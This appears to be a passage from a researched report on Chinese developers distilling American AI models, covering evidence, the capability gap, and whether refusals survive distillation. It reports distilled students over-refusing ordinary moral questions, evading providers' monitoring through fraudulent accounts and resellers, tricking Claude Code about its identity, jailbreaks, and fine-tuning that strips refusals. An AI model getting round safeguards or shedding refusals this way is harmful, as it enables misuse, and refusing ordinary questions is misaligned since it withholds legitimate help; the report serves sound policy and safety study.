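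Alibaba's own researchers published a more systematic procedure in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working together on programming problems. They trained a smaller model on the plans so that it could organise such work.

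An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In these cases the researchers themselves used the American outputs, whereas American officials and companies often warn that distilled abilities could pass to the Chinese military from commercial developers.

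These documents identify the teacher, and often the student and the number of training examples, so they avoid the main weakness of the evidence from traffic. They also suggest that the researchers saw nothing to hide. But most of the documented cases are small. One training set has 10,750 examples, about a seventieth as many as DeepSeek used for R1's students, and the published projects concern research models or narrow skills. The documents do not show how Moonshot trained Kimi K3 or what DeepSeek put into R1.

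Not all of the published work is clearly unauthorised, either. OpenAI's ban on training competing models has exceptions, and the industry generally accepts academic distillation if the results do not compete with the teacher model. A university experiment may be covered by that custom, but Alibaba has a weaker claim to it because it sells AI services built on Qwen.

Reuters also found that the practice had spread beyond research. Chinese companies have developed software to automate it and employ specialists to prepare the training material. A former Alibaba engineer said the practice is appealing because a team pays only once for an American model's answer to a hard question, keeps the useful examples and can train on them repeatedly.

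The government documents support a weaker version of what the American agencies believe about Beijing. In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy on AI in manufacturing that encourages companies to train, fine-tune and distil models. Reuters found no instruction to distil American models specifically. A government that promotes distillation could easily know that companies use the strongest teacher models available and still not have ordered or approved any fraudulent accounts.

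### From traffic to training

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) said there is strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation to extract abilities from American models. Toner directs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. She added that it is unclear from public information how much the practice has helped Chinese developers. Its effect is harder to establish because there are intermediate steps between a request on an American server and a finished Chinese model.

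The exchange counts are hard to interpret. They come from the companies that make the accusations, and, as SCSP cautions, nobody outside those companies has verified them. Anthropic does not define an exchange. An agent that writes software sends a new request each time it reads a file or runs a test, so a single task can produce dozens of requests. If MiniMax's tasks took 50 requests each, its 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 tasks.

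Resellers make it harder to tell who sent a request. Many people in China use them simply because American companies do not sell to them directly. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic must have had some way to separate the two, and any errors in doing so would affect its counts. Evidence that led to named researchers, as in DeepSeek's case, is less open to this problem than evidence based only on shared infrastructure.

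Even when a request clearly comes from a Chinese developer, it may have nothing to do with training. Engineers use Claude to write ordinary software, and companies test rival models on large sets of questions to compare them with their own. The agencies themselves write that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for internal software development. Anthropic replies that distillation looks different from these uses, and that it saw variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. This pattern is good evidence of systematic collection, because a test of a rival model can also involve many similar prompts but would not normally need so many fraudulent accounts or ask Claude to reconstruct its reasoning.

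It is weaker evidence of how a developer used the answers. A developer may discard most of them, use them in an experiment that fails, or use them to train only a grader or a small internal model. It may also use Claude only to write problems for reinforcement learning. The accusers can't observe any of this. Training records or employee testimony could settle it, but no one has made either public.

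As a simpler proof, some people cite the Chinese models that users have often noticed introducing themselves as ChatGPT or Claude. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes did this when it came out. This suggests that the training data contained text by or about the other model, but it does not show how the text got there. It could have come from the many chatbot conversations published on the web, such as the 70,000 that Vicuna's builders collected. DeepSeek gave the same explanation for its base model when it mentioned OpenAI answers on web pages.

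A model that gives its own name may still have been distilled from another model, because a distiller can delete every sentence in which the teacher names itself, or get the teacher to use another name from the start. The American agencies allege that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. They do not say why, but answers collected that way would name MiniMax instead of Claude.

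## How much of Chinese models' progress does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to the investigation in AsiaOne. All three spoke anonymously and gave no figures. Dmitri Alperovitch, a critic of the practice and co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, Just Security reports.

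Nobody has published the experiment that would answer this question. The indirect evidence suggests that distillation saves Chinese developers time and computing power, especially in fields that are new to them, but does not show that distillation is the main cause of their progress.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of benchmark results from the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model on sale, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

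Epoch AI uses its own combined measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* give separate estimates for cybersecurity alone.

| Source | Models compared with the best closed or American ones | Delay in months |
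|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese, 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 by a stricter test) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 from Z.AI, cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 from Z.AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 |

These figures don't show a clear narrowing overall. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models grew slightly, and the lower figure for December comes from a different index. Some comparisons support the official's premise. In AISI's earlier tests, open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind in cybersecurity. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, so short delays are not new or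 unique to China.

The real gap may also be larger than these indexes suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public tests. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

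### Epoch AI's estimate of the computing saved

Chinese developers have much less computing power than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If Chinese models are only a few months behind, something must be making up for part of this deficit.

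In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether distillation could make up for a shortage of computing power. If a company has a tenth of its rival's computing power but distillation lets it reach the same result with a third as much as the rival needs, its effective deficit falls from tenfold to about 3.3-fold. Epoch AI found weak evidence that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold, and guessed that this was probably not enough to cover a tenfold deficit.

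Without distillation, the models trained on R1's outputs would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to reach their scores on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach their scores on a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI found such a large difference between the two tests suspicious, so it looked for cases that covered more skills. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers had also made improvements other than distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a factor of six in that case. Epoch AI inferred from how fast OpenAI's models run that GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time.

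Epoch AI acknowledged that these examples are hard to combine. Olmo 3 needed less training data and GPT-5 mini needed fewer parameters, and nobody knows exactly how either reduction converts into computing power. Distilled models may also do worse outside the benchmarks.

Another weakness is that R1's students and GPT-5 mini are much smaller than their teachers, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is hardly a compressed version of a larger model. The saving for a model that size could be quite different. Part of the saving in R1's students may also come from learning to reason at length, which reinforcement learning can partly teach without a teacher model, as it did in DeepSeek's experiment with a 32B model.

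Other explanations for the small gap also have some support. One is that developers copy one another's ideas without using model outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team that knew only the outlines of its design came fairly close to its performance within seven months. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas favours companies with less computing power, because the leaders can read those companies' papers too.

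In *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded in July 2026, Lambert and Brand suggest that Chinese developers have gained a lot of computing power from smuggled chips, data centres abroad and domestic chips. In their view, the developers also have far fewer customers to serve, which leaves more chips free for research, and have begun to buy training data. Lambert and Brand had visited many of the companies that spring, but they give no figures to support these impressions.

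### Starting a skill and improving it

Nathan Lambert has argued throughout 2026 that distillation matters less than American officials and companies suggest. In February he estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to 20 billion tokens. He accepted that so much data could noticeably improve a model, but did not consider it crucial. He thought DeepSeek's far smaller number of exchanges would have a negligible effect.

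Lambert's main reason is the growing role of reinforcement learning. A teacher's reasoning traces can start a model reasoning in a particular way, but the model then has to improve through its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and a developer cannot replace them with another model's answers. When developers did little reinforcement learning, imitation accounted for a much larger share of the improvement over the base model. He therefore expects distillation to keep losing importance.

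Lambert applied this argument to Kimi K3 in July, writing in the Interconnects article *Kimi K3* that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Claude Fable 5, which the American security agencies name as a teacher of K3, came out in early June, less than seven weeks before Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 in that time. Moonshot could still have added a late round of fine-tuning, and older Claude models were available for longer.

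In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026), Ben Thompson takes the opposite view, arguing that distillation has become more valuable as reinforcement learning has grown because Chinese developers can use American models as teachers instead of building every training environment themselves. Lambert took him to mean that these developers use the strongest models to grade attempts, and replied that this would be far too expensive, since a large training run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts.

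The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than the cost, though. If the attempts averaged 50,000 tokens, the grader would read 1 to 2 trillion tokens. At the $5 per million that OpenAI charged for input to GPT-5.6 Sol, that would cost $5 million to $10 million, plus the cost of the grader's own output. A company that trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters might well pay that. But it would also have to get tens of millions of requests past the seller's monitoring and wait for a slow model to answer them. That is more requests than Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. Lambert also doubts that a stronger grader would help more than one built for the task.

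#### Why a good start could matter

Even if reinforcement learning produces most of the improvement, it may depend on a start that the developer cannot easily get alone. In DeepSeek's method, a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and learns nothing if they all fail. If it solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>16</sup>.

With a success rate of one in 1,000, that chance is 1.6 percent, so the model learns from hardly any of its problems. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises the rate to one in 20, the chance rises to 56 percent. Without the teacher, the developer would need about 820 attempts at each problem to have the same chance, which would take roughly 50 times as much computing. The extra computing needed falls quickly once the model begins to succeed, but a company short of chips may not have enough at the start.

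Lambert partly agrees. He thinks distillation probably helps most when a developer enters a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. In the podcast he estimates the benefit at a few months in a specific field. Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, whom Stratechery quotes, go further. They argue that distillation shortens "the costly final gap" between a strong base model and one near the frontier, so it can account for much of a model's advantage over rivals even if it accounts for little of the model's total ability.

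But developers have other ways to start. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any teacher's reasoning traces. A developer can also generate many answers with its own model and train on the correct ones, or pay experts to write solutions. American companies buy a lot of expert work from specialised data vendors. Kevin Xu, who visited most of China's leading AI developers in 2026, writes in Interconnected that China has no comparable industry and that one team found local vendors' data too poor to use. He thinks some developers distil because they lack good data, a shortage that China could fix much more easily than its shortage of advanced chips.

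Data from a teacher model may save a good deal of time even if other sources could replace it. The time saved probably varies by field. Mathematics and programming have plenty of problems with checkable answers and many open-weight models that can serve as teachers, while a new kind of scientific or office work may have neither.

### When the student beats its alleged teacher

The White House memo of April 2026 claimed that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they may appear to on selected benchmarks. The next day, Lebovic (2026) answered with a counterexample in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. Z.AI's GLM-5.1 was allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6 and came out about two months after it. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on many public benchmarks and in a private test of hacking skill.

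The test had ten scenarios built on real security flaws that Lebovic's team had found, including one that allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a large American bank. Each model could use up to 5 million or 25 million tokens, and earned a perfect score only if it found and exploited the flaw by itself. The flaws were not public, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, also allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, also outscored that model. An earlier large Qwen model had done badly despite good scores on public benchmarks, so the test can apparently detect the weakness that the White House described.

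This is good evidence that copies don't always fall short, but ten scenarios cover only a small range of work. Lebovic notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both new at the time, outperformed GLM-5.1. Government tests of its successor, GLM-5.2, were less favourable. AISI found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks, but only to the older Opus 4.5 on longer ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

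If Z.AI did distil Opus 4.6, the result suggests that distillation doesn't fully explain GLM-5.1's performance, because Z.AI must have added something to beat the model it learned from, such as its own reinforcement learning or data from other sources. The result does not show how well GLM-5.1 would have done without Claude's answers.

### Why a steady gap does not settle it

If distillation drives Chinese progress, each new American model gives Chinese developers better answers to train on as soon as it goes on sale. Chinese models should then stay a few months behind, the time it takes to collect the answers and train on them. If computing power, shared research and good engineering drive progress, the delay should also stay about the same as long as the two countries' resources grow at similar rates. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in capability has changed little because the gap in computing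 power has changed little.

Kimi K3 shows why distillation's contribution is hard to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, is confident that Moonshot distilled Claude. But he also reports that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so whatever Moonshot took from Claude did not put K3 above that trend. The trend itself could still depend on distillation, since the alleged campaigns go back to late 2024.

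### What would separate the explanations?

An effective cut in access to American models would help show how much distillation contributes. Chinese models should fall steadily further behind if distillation is the main cause of their progress, but lose a few months and then resume their earlier pace if it is a convenience. Xu predicts a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax, because developers inside large technology companies can use data from their other businesses. A difference between the two groups would be informative, though the allegations against Alibaba suggest that large companies value American outputs too.

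Chinese developers are unlikely to lose all access to American models' outputs, because they could still use resellers, answers they had already saved, or open-weight models trained on those outputs.

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview provided a partial test. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Only selected defenders could use it, yet within five months Z.AI had released GLM-5.3, which also has strong abilities of this kind. Z.AI apparently did not need access to Mythos Preview to achieve this. But it may have distilled GPT-5.5, which also came out in April, was on general sale, and showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The American agencies list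 GPT-5.5 among the models that Z.AI allegedly distilled.

Researchers could also compare how far Chinese models lag on tasks that closed models perform and on tasks they refuse. If distillation explains much of Chinese models' progress, they should be further behind on the refused tasks. Chinese models are 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity and about 3 months behind overall, which fits this prediction. However, the two figures come from different indexes and different Chinese models, and open-weight models also tend to do worse on long tasks, which are common in cybersecurity.

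American developers of open-weight models are another useful comparison, because they have more reason to obey the terms that forbid distillation. The best of their models, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in December 2026, 84 days more than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meyer and Buhler's argument would lead us to expect such a difference, but better engineering at Moonshot or different priorities at Amazon could also explain it. Not all American companies abstain from distillation, either. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026).

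The most direct test would be to train the same base model several times, with the same problems and the same reinforcement learning. Before the reinforcement learning, one version would train on a leading closed model's reasoning traces, one would train on an older open-weight model's, and one would have no teacher. The comparison with the older teacher matters because Chinese developers would still have such models if they lost access to American ones. Researchers would have to compare the versions after reinforcement learning, which might erase an early advantage or enlarge it. A Chinese developer that distils could run this experiment today, but Florian Brand doubts that anyone will publish it, since the company would have to reveal how it extracted the closed model's reasoning.

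## Do the teacher's refusals and safeguards carry over?

In its February 2026 statement, Anthropic warned that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using American models to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. Dangerous abilities would then spread without those protections. Anthropic reported no test of a distilled model to support this prediction.

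A student can learn to refuse requests as its teacher does, because refusals are part of the teacher model's own behavior, but only if the student's training data contains refusals or something correlated with them. It cannot learn filters, monitoring or account bans from the teacher's answers, because those belong to the service through which the developer sells the model.

### Filters stay with the service

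CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) distinguishes system-level safeguards from model-level ones. One common system-level safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Training on Claude's answers does not give the student a copy of Claude's classifiers, so a distiller who wants classifiers has to build them.

Filters can still influence the student, because they limit which answers a distiller can collect. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a dataset built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is why Moonshot's Kimi K3 could match leading models on standard benchmarks but not in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)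 describes a test on 41 real flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so those models' scores reflect abilities that ordinary customers can hardly use or copy.

Nobody has tested this explanation, and K3 may simply be worse at long, difficult tasks. A gap in ability is also a weaker protection than a refusal, because a developer can close the gap with its own further training.

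### How a student could learn to refuse

Fine-tuning corrects the student only on the prompts in its training data. If those are all mathematics and programming problems, nothing directly teaches it how to respond to a harmful request. Distillers also have a reason to discard any refusals they collect, because a refusal contains no solution and fails the usual checks for a correct answer. The student's response to harmful requests then depends on the model it started from and on the side effects of training.

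Training data that contains refusals can teach the student model to refuse. For example, imitation models from 2023 learned to decline some toxic prompts by training on ChatGPT's answers.

A trait can also pass to a student without appearing in the data. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers altered a teacher's behaviour and trained a student on its output. The student picked up the altered behaviour even though the training data was unrelated to it. The earlier work did not establish how the size of the effect varies with the degree of alteration in the teacher. If weakened refusals can spread this way, harmless-looking data from a compromised teacher could make a student less safe.

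Experiments on refusals are easy to misread because the student models differ before distillation. A base model has no trained refusals to lose, while an instruction-following model usually has some, which further training may weaken. These two cases need separate evidence, as does a third in which the distiller deliberately teaches refusals.

### Students that start without refusals

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a student on harmless questions alone. Their teacher was Meditron-7B, a medical model, which they queried as a customer would. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets and used 25,000 of the answers to train a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters. They put the cost at about $12. They then gave the models 50 harmful medical requests and had an automatic classifier judge whether each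 response was unsafe:

| Model | Gave a substantive answer | Response judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 14% | 66% |
| LLaMA-3 before training | 78% | 46% |
| Student | 94% | 86% |

The student answered nearly every request, but LLaMA-3 had already answered most of them before training. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the student did not learn Meditron's refusals from its harmless answers. The responses also became more harmful. Jahan and Sun think the student learned to give detailed medical procedures without learning when to withhold them. Training on more data raised the share of unsafe responses from 76 percent after 5,000 examples to 86 percent after 10,000.

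Meditron's two scores are hard to reconcile. It supposedly declined 43 of the 50 requests, yet the classifier judged 33 of its responses unsafe, so at least 26 responses must have been counted as both refusals and unsafe. Either many of its refusals contained harmful material or the classifier flagged harmless warnings. On 5,000 further requests, the differences were smaller. The student's responses were unsafe 65 percent of the time, Meditron's 49 percent and the untrained LLaMA's 48 percent. Another model had written these requests as variations on a set of seed prompts, so they are less varied than 5,000 independently written requests would be.

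Jahan and Sun conclude that the student gained Meditron's medical skill but not its safety. Their evidence that the skill transferred is weak, because they measured how closely the student's answers resembled Meditron's, not whether the answers were medically correct. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the student scored 0.42, while LLaMA-3 scored 0.50 before training on Meditron's answers. On a second measure, the student scored slightly higher than LLaMA-3, 0.35 to 0.32. The student was certainly less safe than Meditron, but it may not have copied Meditron closely.

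DeepSeek's distilled models are a more realistic example. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models of the same family and size. Four of the reasoning models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, were distilled from DeepSeek's R1. On a set of harmful requests, the instruction-following models had a safety score of 80 percent and the four distilled models had a score of 20 percent.

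*DeepSeek-R1* reports that these four students started from base models, not from the instruction-following models in the comparison, so the difference in scores is not evidence that distillation destroyed the students' refusals. It does show that DeepSeek's examples taught much less refusal than the training Alibaba and Meta gave their own models. Kini and colleagues did not test R1, so their scores don't show what share of its refusals the students acquired.

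The students did not do worse on everything. These are averages in percent, and lower is better throughout:

| Measure | Instruction-following models | R1's students |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of text, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Personal details revealed, after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| Personal details revealed, after examples of revealing them | 96.5 | 49.7 |
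| Ordinary moral questions refused | 0.5 | 32.0 |

In the privacy test, the model received a prompt containing details such as people's email addresses, then a request for one of them. The students protected this information much better. But they also refused nearly a third of ordinary moral questions, which a useful model should answer.

The averages don't show how much the students differed. Nearly all of the increase in stereotyping came from the smallest student, which gave stereotyped answers 39 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for its counterpart. The other three differed from their counterparts by at most one point. Toxicity was about 11 points higher in two of the students and 5 and 17 points lower in the other two. The instruction-following models' average also includes one model with no distilled counterpart. Without it, their average toxicity is 20.0, almost the same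 as the students'. These results don't show a general loss of good behaviour, and the sharp difference on harmful requests may be due more to what DeepSeek's examples left out.

### Students that lose their refusals

A model that already refuses harmful requests can refuse fewer of them after a developer trains it on harmless requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three teacher-student pairs from Meta's LLaMA, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. The students had 2 or 3 billion parameters, the teachers had 7 to 9 billion, and all of them had already had safety training.

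The researchers trained each student on a public collection of ordinary instructions. Half of the loss compared the student with the collection's own answers, and half compared it with the teacher's full probabilities. The researchers also varied the prompt template, which is the format of the text given to the student. Some students trained with the special markers that chat models normally use to separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and others trained on plain text. The main tests used the markers for every student.

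SORRY-Bench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage with which each student complied:

| Student and test | Before training | Fine-tuning without a teacher, chat format | Distillation, chat format | Distillation, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| LLaMA, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
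| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |

Distillation in the chat format weakened refusals in all six rows, and compliance with harmful requests roughly tripled in two of them. But fine-tuning on the same instructions without a teacher weakened refusals slightly more in three of the rows. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from further training on harmless tasks, regardless of who wrote the answers. The teachers could refuse harmful requests, but the training data didn't include any.

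Training on plain text reduced the damage, but it also improved instruction following less. Gemma's score for following instructions rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the chat format but only to 23.6 with plain text. Some of the damage also reappeared when the team tested the students on plain text. In that test, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0 percent of the requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 19.9 percent before training.

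The researchers measured how much training changed each student's refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. On their similarity scale, 1 means no change. After distillation in the chat format, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for LLaMA. After distillation on plain text, it was at least 0.97 for all three. These measurements fit the results for Gemma and Qwen, but LLaMA's compliance on HarmBench more than doubled after plain-text training even though its refusal direction barely changed, so changes in the direction cannot fully explain changes in compliance.

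Training with a teacher sometimes preserved more of the student's refusals. When the Gemma student trained in the chat format but its teacher saw plain text, compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose to only 18.3 percent, compared with 53.2 percent without a teacher. Budathoki and colleagues attribute most of the loss of refusals to the student's format, but for Gemma, distillation produced the large increase in compliance only when the student and teacher both used the chat format. Nobody has explained why this combination matters so much.

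A customer of a closed model could not repeat this experiment exactly, because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities. The results without a teacher are still relevant, because fine-tuning on purchased text uses the same kind of loss. The team updated only a small set of added weights but expects full retraining to have a similar effect, though perhaps of a different size.

The models that Kini and colleagues classify under supervised fine-tuning are closer to ordinary distillation from text. These s1.1 models are instruction-following Qwen models trained on R1's answers to the thousand questions of *s1*. Their text scored 41.9 percent for toxicity, more than twice the comparison models' figure. Even after being shown examples of refusing to reveal personal details, they revealed them in 82.7 percent of cases, compared with 22.4 percent for the comparison models. They also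 refused 82.7 percent of ordinary moral questions. The smallest model refused every one, which looks more like a failure to give the required one-word verdict than excessive caution. Training on a thousand examples of careful reasoning can evidently disrupt much of what a small model learned before.

### Students taught to refuse

A distiller can teach a student to refuse by including harmful requests in the training and using a teacher that declines them. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had distilled refusals from safety-trained models. It also cites two studies in which training on such a teacher's text may have produced a less safe student. In one of them, by Jahan and Sun, the student never saw a harmful request during training, so the experiment does not show that teaching refusals fails.

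Several projects from 2026 use on-policy distillation for this purpose. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a way to restore refusals to a model that has lost them without erasing what it has learned since. The student starts as a copy of the damaged model and has two teachers. For a token at position *t*, the target distribution is

*q<sub>t</sub>* = *p*<sub>safe</sub> if the prompt is harmful, and *p*<sub>task</sub> if it is an ordinary task.

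Here *p*<sub>safe</sub> comes from the original model, before it lost its refusals, and *p*<sub>task</sub> comes from the damaged model. Training thus pulls the student back towards refusing harmful requests while keeping it close to its existing skill on ordinary tasks. To save computation, the method matches the teacher's probabilities individually only for the most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

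One danger is that the student learns to refuse too much. *SafeSteer* (2026) used an extreme teacher, a model adjusted to refuse almost any request. The researchers gave 805 harmless instructions to the teacher, the student and the model from which the student had started. The teacher refused nearly all of them, but the other two did not refuse excessively. This held for all four models on which the researchers tried the method. *SafeSteer* reports that the student had still acquired the teacher's safety features. A student can apparently learn to refuse harmful requests without copying everything else its teacher does.

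These methods need the teacher's probabilities, which a closed model does not provide, but the model that teaches safety can be different from the one that teaches skills. A distiller could buy programming solutions from a closed model and use an open-weight model to teach refusals. If the student began as an instruction-following model, its earlier version could teach them instead. The distiller could also collect written refusals from a closed model and add them to the fine-tuning data, although the filters around that model might block some requests before it could answer.

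The choice of starting model may matter too. *Can Native Safety Travel?* describes SafeLM, whose developers built safety into pre-training instead of adding it at the end. SafeLM stayed safe under later fine-tuning, whereas refusals added after pre-training can weaken even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. The paper examines whether on-policy distillation can pass this built-in safety to other models, which had been little studied.

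Students can also be repaired after distillation, at least on a small scale. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) adjusted finished students without the data used to distil them. They trained each student on pairs of better and worse answers, while limiting how much its weights and its predictions on other text could change. In the students distilled after pre-training, a measure of preference for the better answer improved by 5 to 9 percent for moral judgements and 2 to 5 percent for truthfulness. The students became at most 1.6 percent worse at predicting text from the task they had learned through distillation. These were old GPT-2 models with at most 760 million parameters, and the team did not test refusals.

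### Government tests of Chinese models

Official evaluators of Chinese models test released products, usually without knowing how the developer trained them. In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models alongside four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

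Later reports on Moonshot's Kimi models give no comparable rate. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it published results on ability and political censorship but none on harmful requests. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which means its compliance with harmful requests has practical consequences. However, the network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

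Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did better in some tests. It refused most of CAISI's 30 hacking requests, all of which had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Public jailbreaks made little difference and often led to less detailed answers. But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit as an agent, without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

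American agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI of distilling American models, so the weak results fit Anthropic's prediction, but they don't prove that distillation caused the weakness. After collecting a teacher's answers, a developer decides how much safety training to add, and one that adds little would probably release a permissive model even if it hadn't used a teacher. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did better although Z.AI allegedly distilled the same families of models as its competitors, which suggests that these decisions matter.

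The comparison with American models is also uneven. In its GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI left the American models' filters on, as customers would find them, and ran the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who had downloaded them might. This is a sensible way to compare the products, but it doesn't separate the strength of a model's refusals from the strength of the filters around it. To test whether refusals carry over, researchers would need to run the teacher without its filters and compare two versions of the student with identical safety training, only one of which had learned from the teacher's answers. Nobody has published such a test for any of these models.

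The safeguards in a distilled model depend heavily on the distiller, who chooses the starting model, decides whether the training data includes refusals, and can add safety training and filters afterwards. Training only on harmless examples is a poor way to pass on refusals and may weaken those the student already has, so a distiller who does nothing about safety will probably get a less safe model. Some distillers will have little incentive to do more, because safety training costs money and can make a model worse at other tasks, a loss researchers call the "safety tax".

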